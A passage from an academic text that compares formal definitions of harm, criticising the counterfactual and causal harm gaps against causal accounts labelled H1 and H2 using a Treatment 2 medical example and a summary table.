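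The paper's main text instead uses a "counterfactual harm gap", which is Richens and colleagues' expected harm calculated with the system's internal model. The bound printed for this gap is wrong, because it implies a harm of 1 when both decisions always have good results and the harm is actually 0. The corrected bound gives a range from 0 to 0.2 for Treatment 2. Dividing the counterfactual gap by the probability of a good outcome under the baseline gives the causal gap, which for Treatment 2 is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

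Bellot and colleagues present the causal harm gap as a version of the causal account of harm and cite Beckers and colleagues as an example of that account. But its formula differs from H1 and H2 in several ways. It has no default utility, although labelling some outcomes as harmful partly serves the same purpose. It compares *d*₁ with one chosen baseline, whereas H2 allows any alternative in the model. It also tests whether another decision would have done harm in a case that went well, while H1 and H2 test whether the actual event caused a bad outcome.

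The largest difference is that the causal harm gap has no witnesses. It is a but-for comparison, so it cannot detect harm in cases of preemption. Treatment 2 shows how much this matters:

| Question about Treatment 2 | Answer |
|---|---|
| What fraction of untreated survivors would it have killed? (causal harm gap) | 0.2 |
| What fraction of the patients it killed would have survived untreated? | 0.5 |
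| What fraction of the patients it killed did it harm, under H1 and H2? | 1 |

The last row assumes that being cured is the default and that the model has separate variables for the allergic reaction and for death from the disease.
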